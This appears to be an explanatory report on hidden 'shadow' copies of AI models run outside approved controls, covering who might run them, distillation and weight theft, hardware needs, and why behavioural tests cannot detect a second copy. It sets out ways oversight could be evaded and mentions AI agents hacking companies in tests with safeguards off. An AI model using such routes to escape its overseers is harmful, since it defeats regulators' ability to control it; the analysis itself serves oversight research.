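# Unsanctioned parallel copies of AI systems: how they could be run and whether they can be detected

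## What an unsanctioned parallel copy is

An unsanctioned parallel copy is a second copy of an AI system that somebody runs outside the controls that apply to the first. Suppose a laboratory has promised a regulator to run its newest model only under certain conditions. Software logs every session, a filter blocks dangerous requests, a person must approve any long autonomous task, and outside testers may question the model whenever they like. Inspectors visit the data centre, question the model, read the logs and correctly find everything in order. But in another building, engineers have loaded a copy of the same model file onto a second cluster of chips. That cluster runs the model with no filter and no logs, and the inspectors don't know it exists.

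### Weights, instances and systems

The file in this story holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. A large model has billions of them. To use the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of AI chips, which compute an output from each input. This process, called inference, reads the weights without changing them. A copy of the file works exactly as well as the original, and copying doesn't change the original, so the model that the inspectors question behaves the same after the copying as before.

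An instance is one running copy of a model on particular hardware. A commercial service runs many instances of the same weights at once to keep up with its users, so having many copies is not a sign of wrongdoing. The instances on the hidden cluster may do the same arithmetic as the declared ones, but they run in a different setup, and different people know about them.

An AI model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system, according to Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines a system as including prompts and retrieval databases as well as the weights and architecture, because these additions strongly influence what the system can do. It mentions the chatbot Grok 3, whose system prompt (standing instructions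 that precede every user's message) reportedly once included one to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Deleting that instruction would change the system but would not change its weights. The exact boundary between a model and a system is contested, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reviews the competing definitions partly because laws seek to give model providers and system providers different duties.

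The control architecture consists of the measures outside the model that keep its use within approved limits, such as monitoring, filters, access rules, logging, human approval and outside testing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the usual protections on public systems as training to refuse harmful requests, content filters and usage restrictions. Refusal training is not part of the control architecture because it changes the weights. Anyone who copies the weights therefore copies the refusals too, but has to rebuild the filters and usage restrictions to keep them. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and have somewhat different weights from the public model. Whether a hidden helpful-only version counts as a copy of the declared model or only as a closely related model depends on how much difference one tolerates.

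A shadow copy is a functionally equivalent system that somebody runs outside the approved control architecture without the knowledge of those entitled to oversee it. Two systems are functionally equivalent if they give the same outputs, or the same probabilities of outputs, for the same inputs, exactly or within a stated tolerance. A laboratory that tells its regulator about an unfiltered research cluster may be running a risky system, but it is not running a shadow copy. A laboratory that keeps quiet about a cluster is not running one either if no law, contract or internal rule obliges it to reveal the cluster. Stix and colleagues use the term internal deployment for any system that only the developing organisation can use. Most internal deployment is ordinary business, and it becomes a shadow copy only when someone entitled to know about it is unaware of it.

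Several related terms also use the word "shadow". In software engineering, a shadow deployment is a new version of a program that runs in the background alongside the old one, on the same traffic, so engineers can compare the two before switching. Shadow AI means staff using AI tools that their employer has not approved. Shadow APIs are unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 of them, whose addresses appeared in the code behind 187 research papers. None of these terms refers to hiding a second copy of a model from its overseers, although shadow APIs raise a related problem because customers cannot see which model answers them. A broader term, rogue deployment, covers running a model without its safety measures, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) applies it to AI agents that run autonomously without human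 knowledge or permission.

### Who might run one, and why

The leaders of the company that built the model are best placed to run such a copy, because they already have the weights and the chips and decide who hears about a project. Part of their motive would be the ordinary wish to avoid filters and approvals that slow work down. Kwon and Casper write that developers use helpful-only models internally because unrestricted models are more valuable for research.

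A company could gain even more by using a hidden copy for AI research. Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour a frontier company has. A company whose model could multiply that labour might earn more by using the model than by selling access to it, and would have good reason to hide this from its rivals. Their worked example supposes that better algorithms normally cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, and that with help from AI they cut it to a ninth. The company then makes a year's ordinary progress in six months, because two successive cuts to a third make a ninth. The ninefold figure is assumed rather than measured, but the example shows how a limit on the amount of research a model may do could slow a company down. The company could evade such a limit by running a hidden copy while its declared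 copy complied.

A few employees might also run a copy without their employer's knowledge. Stix and colleagues give the example of a "rogue employee" who misuses an internal system, uses a next-generation model for private ends, or tampers with the training of its successors so that they stay loyal to that employee. Such employees could gain money or influence, but they would be in a weaker position than the company's leaders because they would also have to deceive the company. The company has logs, security staff and a strong reason to look for the copy.

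A government's motive depends on whose rules it wants to escape. A state that has agreed with other states to limit military AI could deceive its foreign overseers by running an unrestricted copy for its armed forces or intelligence services. The developer might help, willingly or under pressure. Stix and colleagues list government partners among the groups that might receive access to an internal model, whether companies grant it voluntarily or governments demand it. A state might also prefer to keep the copy secret from the developer, for instance because the developer's terms forbid the intended use, and would then have to steal the weights.

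Thieves include foreign states, rival companies and criminal groups. Some would copy the weights and run them on their own hardware. Others would leave the weights in place and run hidden jobs on the developer's machines, a possibility that Stix and colleagues also mention. The thief's main gain is avoiding the cost of developing the model. Just Security points out that Chinese laboratories already acquire frontier capabilities without the compute, engineering and safety costs that produced them, by distilling American models (training one model on the outputs of another). Stealing the weights would bring the same saving more directly. A thief has also made no promise to keep the controls in place, so its copy runs outside them from the start. The developer, having failed to protect the weights, may be as anxious as any regulator to find the copy.

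Stix and colleagues worry about the leadership case mainly because of its possible effect on political power. In one of their scenarios, an executive and a few trusted researchers receive unrestricted access to the company's next model. Corporate abuse usually needs intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, and a coup needs many conspirators. If AI systems replaced these people, a handful of individuals could accumulate economic or political influence with far fewer witnesses, perhaps gradually and without a plan. Outsiders might also miss the growth in the model's abilities. Large hardware purchases have so far been a visible sign of progress, but improvements in software alone would not require them.

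This is hypothetical, as Stix and colleagues say. The argument about hardware is also narrower than it may seem. A company can improve its algorithms without buying chips, but a copy that does the work of thousands of people still needs hardware, even if the company uses machines it already owns. However, their scenarios concern undisclosed internal use in general, where outsiders at least know that they are seeing little. A parallel copy would add false reassurance, because inspectors would have a clean record from the declared system and might reasonably stop looking.

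### What the public record holds

Nobody has publicly documented a developer or state hiding a second copy of a frontier model alongside a declared one. Several documented events partly resemble this.

The closest practice to running an unsanctioned parallel copy is running models inside laboratories with the safeguards off. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the 2026 test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has said that its Claude models lacked the safety monitoring of the public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the evaluations laboratories publish before a release may not have been representative of where the model had actually been used. So the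 same family of models ran under two sets of controls, and the version that outsiders could use had the stricter set. Both companies acknowledged the difference themselves, though only after the incidents, and there can be honest reasons for it. For example, testing what a model is able to do may require turning its safeguards off. These episodes show a gap between public and internal controls, but they are not evidence that anyone concealed a copy.

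*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a handful of outsiders in a private Discord group gained access to Mythos by guessing where it was located. Anthropic had described the model as too dangerous to release. The users were unauthorised, but the account describes access to the model and mentions no second copy running elsewhere.

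The absence of a known case should probably give little comfort, because outsiders can hardly see the places where a copy could run. When a company releases a system, users complain about it, researchers probe it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment produces no such signals, and that regulators cannot reliably determine for themselves which internal systems exist. Stix and colleagues note that, by OpenAI's own account, GPT-4 was available inside the company for six months before its release. This was not a breach, and it is not evidence of how often companies break agreements, but it shows that long private use is possible. From outside, a hidden copy could therefore look much like no copy at all. The concern has begun to reach policy debate. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) calls for safeguards that cover risky internal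 uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

### Three questions for an overseer

An overseer who suspects a shadow copy may have any of three questions in mind, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

- **Does another copy exist?** The inspectors in the opening example could question the declared model for a year without learning the answer, since the hidden cluster has no effect on what that model says. They would need evidence from somewhere else, such as hardware, records or people.
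- **Is this unknown system the same model as the registered one?** This question arises only once somebody has found a second system, perhaps a service of unclear origin or a seized machine. There are then two things to compare, and the comparison can succeed or fail on its merits.
- **Is the system shown to inspectors the one in use?** A laboratory might have a single cluster and no hidden building, and still switch the filters on for the visit and off again afterwards, or present one model for testing and give its staff another.

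## How a second copy could arise and what it needs to run

Anyone who wants to run a second copy needs the weights, or a substitute model that behaves much like the original, and enough chips to hold the model in memory. The developer has the weights. A government may host a version on its own networks, a thief may steal the file, and some developers publish their weights. A rival without the weights can train a substitute on the model's answers. These routes differ in how many people have to keep the secret and how closely the copy resembles the original.

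### Degrees of closeness

The closest copy of a model is a byte-for-byte duplicate of its file. Before running a model, however, operators often shrink it by storing each weight with fewer digits, which is called quantisation. A weight that was 0.73218 after training might become 0.73. The rounding changes some of the model's answers but leaves most of them the same. The smaller model needs less memory, so it runs on fewer chips.

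An operator can also train the copied weights further, usually to add specialist knowledge or to remove refusals. This often changes the weights only slightly, and the copy may still answer much as the original does on subjects the operator didn't target.

A distilled model is much further from an exact copy, with its own weights and perhaps far fewer of them. A copy can also be changed in more than one way. For example, a thief could shrink a stolen model and then train it to stop refusing requests.

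### The developer's own copy

A developer already has the weights and nearly all the skills it needs to run a hidden copy of its own model. Its engineers start instances of the model every day, and a hidden one could use the same software on chips that the company already owns or rents. The copy would be identical to the declared model unless the engineers preferred a variant, such as a helpful-only version.

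Several people would still have to know about the copy: somebody who can release the weights from storage, somebody who assigns chips to jobs, and whoever uses the results. If a cloud company owns the chips, it would at least see that a customer is using them, though perhaps not what for.

Cloud companies also run declared instances that the developer can barely see. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve other companies' models to their own customers. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, not Anthropic, and Amazon promises not to share inputs or outputs with the model's developer. This arrangement is proper, but it means that even an honest developer may be unable to tell an overseer what every instance of its model is doing.

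### Versions that governments host

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the US military uses Claude and how little of that use Anthropic can see. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of dedicated models for national security users, through platforms that Anthropic's partners run. Once Anthropic supplies a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot view the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot access the scores and the program cannot intervene. Anthropic's usage policy forbids certain applications by contract, but the company has no technical means of enforcing it.

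This account is based on Anthropic's own evidence. The company had an interest in showing that it could not sabotage military systems, but the government, which had an interest in showing the opposite, did not rebut the evidence.

Claude Gov also differs slightly from the public model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its suppliers to make the model usable for the agency's work. A government version may therefore be closely related to the declared model but not the same file. Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software, so the government keeps the version it received until a newly trained model replaces it. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before use, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises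 those tests.

The usage limits became a public dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its services without the restrictions. He chose the designation. On 27 August the California court ruled this unlawful retaliation. A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ.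 To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider.

Other developers have since moved onto the same networks. Claude was the first model on classified networks, and in February 2026 ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were used only in unclassified settings, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). By May the War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, had announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to deploy AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". These networks are at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which cover secret data and the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). AI's role there may still be limited. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent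 and had no connection to weapons.

As far as anyone knows, none of these is a shadow copy. The companies agreed to supply the models, and the government announced the agreements. But the arrangement removes most of the obstacles to running one. If a state ran extra instances, or used the model for a purpose that its contract or a treaty forbade, the developer would get no signal from the model and would have to learn of it from a person or a document. The network's administrators, the contractor and the officials who use the system would need to know, but most of them would hold security clearances and have a legal duty to keep quiet.

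A copy of a model's weights keeps the refusals the model learned in training. Unlike a contract clause, those refusals could interrupt an operation, and the appeals court's majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. A government that wanted an unrestricted copy would therefore have to ask the developer for a more compliant version or train the refusals away itself.

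### Stolen and published weights

A thief who takes the weights gets an identical copy and needs nobody's cooperation afterwards. The group involved can be very small: the thief, perhaps an insider, and the engineers who get the model running. The developer may never find out, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. According to CNAS, American companies have spent heavily on cybersecurity and on programmes against disloyal insiders for this reason.

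The known cases are modest. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a reduced-precision version of one of Mistral's older models. The same year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, though trade secrets are not the same as a finished model. The Mistral leak is more instructive for an overseer because the file came from a customer, which shows that weights can leak from any party that hosts them.

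A stolen copy also stays as it was on the day of the theft. If the developer releases a better model every few months, the thief has to steal again or fall behind.

If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model, unchanged or after further training, without stealing or concealing anything. The developer may never know. Chinese military bodies appear to use published models in this way. The Jamestown Foundation, a research group, has documented dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. US officials also say that DeepSeek has willingly supported the military, so the developer may well know about some of this use. Other copies of a published model always exist, so an overseer can only ask whether someone who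 promised not to run one, or to run it only under certain controls, is breaking that promise.

### Distilled substitutes

Distillation requires access to a model's answers but not to its weights. In the simplest form, a developer sends the target model many prompts, collects the responses and trains its own model on them. CNAS describes several refinements. The developer can get the target to write out its step-by-step reasoning, which American companies often hide, and train on that. It can have the target remove errors and duplicates from the new model's training data. It can also have the target grade the new model's attempts at hard problems, then use training to reinforce the attempts that scored well. With grading, the new model may gain skill without imitating the target's wording.

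The most detailed published evidence of the practice is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), which accused three Chinese laboratories of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' traffic with that of ordinary customers. Anthropic identified the laboratories from network addresses and from data attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half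 its traffic to it within 24 hours. A distiller can thus keep copying from newer versions of a model, which a single stolen file does not allow.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CNAS cites, estimates that the 16 million exchanges amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek reportedly used for one stage of training its R1 model, and concludes that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". That overstates the difference, because a third of the total is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times the R1 figure. The laboratories also took unequal shares. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 data set. The figures are strong evidence that MiniMax took a great deal and much weaker evidence about DeepSeek,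 although Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own service. OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts on their models in the same month.

In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, principally in China, of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share intelligence with the companies, develop defences with them and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The day before, a House committee had approved a bill that would require the government to publish a list of the attackers and would authorise sanctions against them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes both steps as groundwork that doesn't yet penalise anyone, and notes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation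 is to any particular laboratory.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI went much further in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). They named six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) and wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The agencies advised American developers to watch for anomalous accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation.

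Some details in the advisory must be wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek's distillation took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they say it distilled in that period include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out later. This is a reason to treat the model-by-model lists with caution, but it doesn't refute the general charge, which Anthropic had supported with its own evidence.

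China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis the next day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. The foreign ministry spoke of unfounded accusations and smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). In Xinhua's account, the commerce ministry mostly defended distillation in general and did not address the fraudulent accounts, the part of the charge that is hardest to call common practice.

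It is harder to establish how much the distillers gained than how much they took. CNAS says a proper measurement would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require inputs that no outside analyst has. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. One would expect this if their developers had distilled science and programming skills from American models, but also if they had focused on those skills because they are more profitable.

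Distillation does not reproduce the weights, and the distilled model may not give the same outputs or assign them the same probabilities. Distillation works best for abilities covered by the distiller's queries, so others may be weak or missing. Kratsios conceded in his memorandum that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Defense One (2026) reported. Safeguards don't reliably transfer either. Anthropic considers distilled models unlikely to retain them, though it is not a neutral judge of its rivals' products.

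A distilled model therefore counts as a copy only under a loose tolerance, and recognising it as a descendant is a separate problem. A loose copy may be good enough for a party that wants a model as useful as the declared one and cares little about its ancestry. Distillation is also the only route that requires the copier to keep using the original. The requests pass through the developer's service or a cloud company's, and these firms can notice them, as Anthropic did. A state or company that distilled its own model in house would not send requests through an outside firm that could notice them.

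### The hardware for one copy

Except for the distilled substitute, which may be smaller, each route ends with a file of known size that must fit into the memory of AI chips. The weights of an illustrative model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), each stored in one byte, occupy 1 terabyte. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill twelve and a half chips. Servers usually hold eight chips each, so the operator needs two servers. Their sixteen chips have 1,280 gigabytes in total, which leaves up to 280 for the working memory that each conversation or task requires. The two servers draw roughly 20 kilowatts, about as much as sixteen average American homes.

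The arithmetic is sensitive to precision, and this is where a shrunken copy pays off.

| Storage per parameter | Size of weights | H100 chips needed, in full servers | Power, roughly | Copies on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 2 terabytes | 32 | 40 kW | 31 |
| 1 byte | 1 terabyte | 16 | 20 kW | 62 |
| Half a byte | 0.5 terabytes | 8 | 10 kW | 125 |

At one byte per parameter, 1,000 H100-equivalents hold about 60 copies and draw a little over 1 megawatt, which is small for a data centre. Newer chips have more memory, so a copy needs fewer of them.

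Each copy can serve many sessions at once because a single pass through the weights can produce a token for every session in a batch. For each pass, the chips have to read the weights from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so sixteen of them could in principle read the whole terabyte of weights some 50 times a second. If delays between the chips halve this to 25, a copy would write 25 tokens a second for one user, or 1,000 a second across a batch of 40 sessions. Sixty copies would run 2,400 sessions and write about 5.2 billion tokens a day. These are cautious round numbers. Many current models use only part of their weights for each token, which lets the same chips do considerably more.

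### Why training thresholds miss it

Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on training, which needs far more hardware than running a finished model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at best, so a cluster of 1,000 running at 40 per cent of that rate would need about 290 days to reach the threshold. The same cluster could load 60 copies of a finished model and start running them within a day.

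Starting a second copy of a model does not change the number of operations used to train it. A threshold based on that number may bring the declared model under regulation, and its developer may comply fully, while a second copy goes uncounted. Rules that count hardware can also miss a second copy if they are written for training clusters. President Biden's executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s, a hundred times the cluster in the example and more than 6,000 times the two servers that run a single copy. Proposals for international treaties have also focused mostly on limiting large training runs.

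This choice was reasonable for its purpose, because someone has to train a dangerous model before anyone can run it, and a large training cluster is much easier to find than two servers. But the choice leaves later copying to other rules.

### Whether a small copy matters

A copy small enough to hide might seem too small to worry about, since 1,000 chips look trivial next to the computing capacity a leading developer needs to serve millions of users.

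A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could plausibly meet much of the everyday demand of a very large organisation. GenAI.mil, the American military's unclassified platform, had more than 1.3 million users in its first five months, who wrote tens of millions of prompts, according to the War Department. Over five months the cluster would write about 780 billion tokens. Even if the users sent 90 million prompts, that would allow more than 8,000 tokens for each answer, several times the length of an ordinary reply. The comparison is rough, because demand has peaks and because users also deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, which may use far more tokens than people typing questions.

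At 5.2 billion tokens a day, the cluster would take between 29 and 77 days to write as much text as Lambert estimates the three Chinese laboratories drew from Claude for distillation. Anyone holding a stolen copy could likewise train other models on its output, with no developer monitoring the traffic.

A single copy on two servers is a better test of the objection. Its 40 sessions could all be agents, which work on a task without a person directing each step. Running day and night, they would work as many hours a week as 168 full-time employees. But hours are a poor measure of work, and agents waste many of them. If a substantial task, such as writing a program or searching a network for weaknesses, takes an agent a million tokens, the copy would get through about 86 such tasks a day. The million is an assumption, and the true figure varies enormously with the task and the model, but a task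 would have to take about 86 million tokens before the copy managed only one a day.

How much damage this could do depends on the operator's goal. Some goals need only one success. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked real companies during tests in 2026 did not need to run at commercial scale to cause harm, and a copy with no filter and no logs could keep trying until an attempt worked. Surveillance would not need that scale either, since a few dozen copies could read a great many messages.

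The objection is stronger where the purpose is AI research. A company that wanted a hidden copy to speed up its own progress, as Stix and colleagues fear, would need chips to run the agents and many more to run the experiments they proposed. Sixty copies could suggest ideas faster than 1,000 chips could test them. The secret programme would probably need more chips, or have to borrow capacity from the company's declared machines.

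## What "behaves the same" means, and what no behavioural test can show

The simplest way to check a declared AI system is a black-box test, in which the overseer sends it questions and studies the answers without needing access to its weights, code or hardware. This can help show that two systems behave alike, in a stricter or looser sense, but no number of questions can show that a second system exists.

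### Three grades of equivalence

Two systems f and g are exactly equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input:

f(x) = g(x) for every x

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls this functional equivalence. Two networks can be functionally equivalent even if their weights differ. For example, suppose a network has a single neuron that multiplies its input by 2, replaces any negative result with 0, and multiplies what remains by 3. Changing the 2 to 4 and the 3 to 1.5 gives the same function, because both versions output 6x when the input x is positive and 0 otherwise. In a larger network of this kind, rescaling any neuron in the same way or reordering the neurons within a layer also leaves the function unchanged. Many different weight files therefore produce identical behaviour, and asking a system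 questions cannot by itself show which of them it is using.

Approximate equivalence allows small differences. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, call two systems (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if, for an input x drawn at random from S,

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap allowed between the two outputs, and δ is the largest share of inputs for which the gap may exceed ε. Suppose a model multiplies its input x by one weight, 0.73218, and an operator rounds the weight to 0.73. The two outputs differ by 0.00218x. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and ε is 0.02, the gap stays within ε for inputs up to about 9.17 and exceeds it for the remaining 8 per cent. The rounded copy therefore passes if δ is 0.1 and fails if δ is 0.05.

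Whether a tolerance is sensible depends on what the system is for. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) points out that two classifiers can stay within ε of each other and still choose different labels. If one scores two labels at 0.501 and 0.499, and the other scores them at 0.499 and 0.501, each score differs by only 0.002, but the classifiers choose different labels. A small δ can also mislead, because the few inputs it exempts may be the dangerous ones.

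Neither definition suits a language model that samples its answers. Such a model computes a probability for each possible next token and then picks one at random, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the probabilities instead. Two systems P and Q are distributionally equivalent if

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x and every answer y

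where P(y | x) is the probability that P gives answer y to prompt x. Suppose a model that has to name a colour answers "red" half the time, "blue" 30 per cent of the time and "green" 20 per cent. Two copies of it will give the same answer only 38 per cent of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), so anyone who compared single answers would usually conclude that they were different models. Now suppose another model always answers "red". If a tester sets both models to give only their likeliest answer, they look identical, although in ordinary use they behave quite differently. Gao and colleagues criticise existing audits of AI services for relying on this setting.

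Nobody can check all the probabilities. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a single prompt has about 10^1277 possible 250-token answers. Testers have to draw samples and compare them statistically, as the next section explains.

A single set of weights does not always produce the same probabilities. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice gets 100, because it rounds away the 0.4 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 101. On a busy server, the number of requests in a batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch and still vary with the batch that a request joins.

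*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the output probabilities of four models, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters, change when the same questions are run alongside different sets of other questions. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, but those between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly. The practical standard for language models is therefore distributional equivalence, meaning that their output probabilities match within a tolerance that covers this noise.

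### Two worlds that look the same

All three definitions compare the behaviour of two systems, but an overseer looking for a hidden copy has only one system to test. A short proof shows why testing that system cannot reveal whether a copy exists.

Imagine two worlds. In world A, a developer runs only the sanctioned system. In world B, the developer also runs a hidden copy of it, which answers none of the inspector's prompts and doesn't affect what the sanctioned system answers or how fast.

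The inspector sends a prompt x₁, receives an answer y₁, chooses the next prompt x₂, and so on. Let q be the probability that the inspector chooses a particular prompt, given everything so far, and P the probability that the sanctioned system gives a particular answer, again given everything so far. The probability of a whole transcript is the product

Pr(transcript) = q(x₁) · P(y₁ | x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁, y₁) · P(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂) · …

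Each q is the same in both worlds because the inspector follows the same procedure and has seen the same answers. Each P is the same because the same system is answering. Each transcript therefore has the same probability in world A as in world B.

A test is a rule for turning a transcript into a verdict, so each verdict is equally likely in both worlds too. If a test wrongly reports a hidden copy in 5 per cent of inspections where none exists, it will also report one in 5 per cent of inspections where one does. Its power equals its false-alarm rate, so it does no better than reporting a copy at random in 5 per cent of inspections.

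The proof holds however many questions the inspector asks, however ingenious the inspector is, and however much computing power the test uses. Behavioural testing examines a function, which is the same whether one machine computes it or a thousand do. Asking the model whether it has been copied doesn't help, because copying a file leaves no trace in the original. Reading the declared system's weights doesn't help either, since they are the same whether or not a copy exists.

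So a clean test record should not reassure anyone about hidden copies. An overseer who put the chance of one at 10 per cent before the tests should still put it at 10 per cent afterwards. Tests could change that estimate only by revealing something about the declared model, which is the same whether or not a hidden copy exists. If they showed that the model was unexpectedly good at hacking, the overseer might reasonably suspect that somebody had a stronger motive to hide a copy, but an honest developer with the same model would attract the same suspicion.

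The overseer can detect the copy only if some evidence of it reaches them. That evidence could be text the copy wrote, the electricity its chips use, the money spent on them, a log showing that somebody moved the weights, or an engineer who tells them about it.

The copy could also disturb the tested channel if it shared machines with the declared service, though not if it ran in another building. Requests to the copy might slow the declared system's replies, or join the same batches and slightly shift the probabilities of the declared system's answers. Fu and colleagues suggest that such shifts could reveal a provider's batch size or load. But ordinary customers cause the same disturbances, so the inspector would need a reliable count of declared traffic to recognise any excess.

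### The cost of certainty

The two-worlds argument no longer applies once the overseer has found a second system to compare with the registered one. But proving that the two are exactly equivalent can take an impossible amount of work.

Jagielski and colleagues prove that nobody can copy certain networks exactly without an enormous number of queries. They construct a family of networks that output zero everywhere except inside one small box of inputs. If the box depends on k inputs, each with p possible values, it could be in any of p^k places, and an answer of zero rules out only one of them. In the worst case, finding the box takes about p^k queries. A pixel in an ordinary digital image has 256 possible values, so with k = 10 a network with just 30 neurons in its hidden layer could require 256^10 queries, or about 10^24. At a billion queries a second, that would take nearly 40 million years.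 Distinguishing such a network from one that always outputs zero is just as slow. (A later section deals with developers who deliberately hide behaviour behind a rare trigger.)

Having both networks' weights removes the need for queries, but Jagielski and colleagues also prove that deciding whether the networks are equivalent is NP-hard. A method that was fast in every case would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

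The proof uses one of those problems, subset sum, which asks whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up to a given target. With the numbers 4, 7, 12 and 21 and a target of 28, the answer is yes, because 7 + 21 = 28. With a target of 30, the answer is no, and trying all 16 selections confirms this. A list of 100 numbers has about 10^30 selections.

To turn this into a question about networks, let the first network always output 0. The second has one input for each number, set to 1 to include the number and 0 to leave it out. The numbers themselves serve as its weights, so it can compute s, the sum of the selection. Three neurons then produce a narrow spike at the target T:

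f₂ = max(0, s − T + ½) + max(0, s − T − ½) − 2 · max(0, s − T)

If s equals T, the output is ½. For any other whole number it is 0, because the three terms are all zero below T and cancel above it. The second network therefore differs from the first only on selections that sum to the target. With a target of 30 the two networks are equivalent, and with a target of 28 they disagree on one input out of 16. A fast way to decide equivalence in every case would therefore also solve subset sum quickly.

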